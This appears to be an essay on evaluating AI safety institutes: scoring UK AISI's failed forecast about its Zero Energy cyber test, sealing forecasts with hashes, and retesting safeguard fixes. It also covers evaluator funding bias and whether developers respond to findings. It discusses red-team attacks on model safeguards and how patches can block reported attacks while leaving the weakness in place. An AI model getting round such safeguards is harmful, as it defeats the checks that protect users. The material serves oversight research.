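UK AISI made one forecast with a deadline. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 attempts. UK AISI openly said it was surprised, but the prediction seems to have become public only after it failed, and news reports give different versions of it.

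Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*, a Spanish-language report, says Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that nobody had expected a model to pass the test until the following year. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian article, reports that UK AISI's chief executive expected the network to remain unsolved for at least a few months. All three versions of the forecast were wrong, but some could easily have been right while others were wrong. If a model released in December 2026 had solved the network in January 2027, Engadget's version would have been wrong and Narayan's right.

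None of the versions includes a probability. If UK AISI had been 60% sure that the network would hold, the failed forecast would score 0.36, an ordinary miss. If it had been 95% sure, the score would be 0.90, which would be a good reason to ask how UK AISI reached its forecast.

UK AISI could even dispute that the forecast failed, because a setup error let the models start with more access than intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI will fix this in the next version and test models from both outside and inside the network. UK AISI hasn't used the error as an excuse, but a less candid institute might. A rule written in advance would have settled whether such an error invalidates the result, and whether to count the GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure problem cut short.

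### The problem of small numbers

One failed forecast shows little about an institute, and even ten may not be enough. If a perfectly calibrated institute makes ten independent forecasts at 90% confidence, seven or fewer will come true about 7% of the time. If an overconfident institute's 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, it will still get eight or more out of ten right about 38% of the time, so it could easily look well calibrated.

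With fifty forecasts, an evaluator could tell the calibrated institute from the overconfident one much more reliably. If the evaluator investigated any institute with 40 or fewer correct forecasts, they would investigate the calibrated one about 2% of the time and the overconfident one about 96% of the time.

These figures assume that the forecasts are independent, which is unlikely when they all concern AI. A single unexpectedly capable model could make ten forecasts about cyber tasks wrong at once. If ten forecasts made with 90% confidence were always all right or all wrong, even a perfectly calibrated institute would get all ten wrong 10% of the time. The evaluator should therefore look for forecasts about different capabilities, developers and years.

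An institute could collect more forecasts by having its staff write down, before each test, how likely the model is to solve each task. Testing thirty models on ten tasks each would give 300 forecasts. Forecasts about the same model would tend to be wrong together, so the 300 would provide less information than 300 independent ones, but recording them would take very little effort.

### Sealed forecasts

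Publishing a forecast immediately could reveal what an unreleased model can do, or give developers a target. But if the institute publishes it only after the outcome, outsiders can't tell whether staff changed it. The institute can avoid both problems by publishing a cryptographic hash of the forecast immediately and the forecast itself after the outcome. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Changing one digit of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the text.

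An institute could seal a forecast like this.

1. Staff write down the forecast, its probability, the deadline and the rule for deciding the outcome. They add a long random string at the end.
2. They calculate the hash and send it to an outside body, such as the National Audit Office, which publishes it with the date.
3. On a date fixed in advance, the institute publishes the text and the random string.
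4. Anyone can recalculate the hash. If it matches the one published earlier, the text is the same.
5. Someone outside the institute decides the outcome and calculates the score.

The random string stops people from guessing. Without it, someone who knew the wording but not the probability could calculate the hash for every whole percentage from 0% to 100% and see which one matched.

Anthropic already uses hashes to record flaws that its models find in open-source programs. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 flaws in a public ledger. Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the program's maintainers, readers can see only the hash and a date. After the report they can also see how severe the flaw is, and when the disclosure period ends they can see which program it affects. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, it marks the entry as withdrawn but leaves the hash in the ledger, so it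 can't quietly remove its mistakes.

The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it. Staff could therefore write a forecast after the event and give it an old date, which would defeat the purpose of sealing it. For this reason, an outside body should publish the hash.

A dishonest institute could also seal two opposite forecasts and open only the correct one. To prevent this, institutes should number their forecasts and open all of them on schedule, and the evaluator should give any unopened forecast the worst possible score. If a forecast has to stay classified, a cleared reviewer could check the hash and the outcome privately and publish only the score.

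### Warnings that developers act on

When an AI institute reports a dangerous weakness to a developer and the developer fixes it before release, no harm follows, so the warning looks like a false alarm to an outsider. A warning of an attack looks the same when governments prevent the attack. But an AI institute can often test the model before and after the fix.

In a hypothetical example, testers try 50 attacks on a model's safeguards and report them to the developer. After the fix, they repeat those attacks on the new version and try 50 new ones of the same kind on both the old and new versions.

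| | Succeed on the old version | Succeed on the fixed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 reported attacks | 30 | 2 |
| 50 new attacks | 28 | 25 |

The first row shows that the warning was right and the developer acted on it. But the new attacks worked almost as often after the fix, so the developer had mostly blocked the particular attacks in the report and left the underlying weakness in place. Testers who repeated only their original attacks would have missed this.

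The new attacks have to stay hidden from the developer, which is difficult when the model runs on the developer's computers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that addresses this problem. Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and that this would matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

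Intelligence agencies seldom get evidence this good, because they can't replay a crisis without the warning. But a retest shows only that the weakness was real, not that anyone would have exploited it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, also warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results may reveal little about settings other than those tested.

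Retests also require access to the model both with and without safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that government and other outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, so they couldn't compare the two versions. UK AISI did its Zero Energy runs with the models' cyber safeguards off, so those runs couldn't show the safeguards' effect either.

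A warning can be correct even if no fix follows. Anthropic had reported 5,087 software flaws by 2 November but knew of fixes for only 629, or 12%. Yet security firms it had engaged confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. The two groups only partly overlap, because Anthropic sent many reports without this review. Still, an evaluator who counted only fixes would wrongly treat most of the reports as false alarms. Evaluators should count a warning as correct if a second team can reproduce the problem in the version of the software it was about, and score the fix separately.

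### What the customers want

AI institutes have several kinds of customer. Developers want to know what to fix before release, so they need findings they can reproduce. In a May 2026 post on outside evaluations, OpenAI explained that a model's performance depends partly on its "harness", the setup that lets it use tools and keep track of its work. A developer that doesn't know which harness the testers used may be unable to reproduce a failure.

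Security agencies want to know what to tell the organisations they protect. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to fix flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems they can't monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, who wrote the advice, acknowledged that only the urgency was new. The test may have had more effect on another recommendation, reported by Engadget, to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

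Ministers want to know how soon they have to act and what their options are. On 30 November, the day before UK AISI published the Zero Energy result, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI was at a "tipping point" and promised to put it at the top of the G20's agenda. UK AISI may have influenced him, but the public can't tell whether he had seen the result.

A single satisfaction figure would hide these differences. It could also reward lenient testing. If a model has ten serious faults, a strict tester might find eight and delay the release by a month, while a lenient one might find two and cause no delay. The developer would have an obvious reason to rate the lenient tester higher.

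Commercial and nonprofit testers may feel this pressure directly. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports developers publish about their models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and some outside evaluators received money from developers they helped to evaluate. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research. If developers can choose their auditors, they will have reason to choose lenient ones.

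A government institute depends on developers for voluntary access to their unreleased models, though not for money. The terms of access can weaken a tester's findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause in an agreement could let a developer stop adverse findings from appearing at all. It also gives a better example, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave nonpublic information to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and let it publish its report without their approval. Outsiders rarely learn such terms. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that only three of the 20 evaluation reports it examined gave details of how the auditor was chosen, its conflicts of interest or its contract.

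To check for this bias, an evaluator can see whether a developer's ratings fall as the number of serious faults in a report rises.

### Whether companies respond to findings

A developer's response to a finding is better evidence than its rating. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, searched for public evidence of such responses. It collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings.

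| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met the authors' criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific, proportionate and public company response | 154 (86%) |

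A company counted as responding only if it documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments did little with the findings either. The paper reports some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Public evidence proves that companies responded to only 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%, but the true figure could be much higher. A company that fixed a problem privately, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, which is a reason to expect many such cases.

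The totals also can't be used to grade UK AISI or CAISSI, because they combine findings from many kinds of evaluator. They leave out everything the institutes told developers privately, and developers may respond more often to private reports, which let them fix a problem before it becomes public.

An evaluator with access to developers' records could narrow the range, much as survey researchers follow up people who didn't answer. They could pick 30 of the 154 findings at random and look for dated changes to the model or its safeguards. If 12 had private fixes, about 62 of the 154 probably did. Adding the 25 public responses would give 87 out of 179, or 49%. Allowing for the small sample, the true share would probably lie between 35% and 62%. The evaluator should also retest the fixes where possible, because a record of a change doesn't prove that the change worked.

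### Questions tied to a decision

Interviews about particular decisions can fill in what the records don't explain.

| Customer | Decision | Questions | Document to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Whether to release a model | Which safeguards did you change after reading the report? Which findings did you reject, and why? Did the testers see the final version? | The log of changes before release |
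| NCSC | What to advise organisations after the Zero Energy test | When did you first see the result? Which recommendations would you have left out or delayed without it? | Drafts of the advice from before the test |
| Minister | Whether to propose a law on AI testing | How soon did you expect models to break into a well-defended network before you read the report, and how soon afterwards? Which option did you drop or add? | Briefing papers from before and after the report |

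The NCSC's answers call for some caution, because it helped review the simulated network and so has an interest in the test looking useful. A developer may also claim that it had already planned a change, to avoid admitting that its own staff had missed a problem. If the log shows that work on the change began two days after the report arrived, the interviewer can ask about the timing.

As in surveys of intelligence customers, the interviewer shouldn't work for the institute, and the results should appear as counts rather than percentages. If an institute tests models from five developers, one changed answer moves the satisfaction rate by 20 percentage points.
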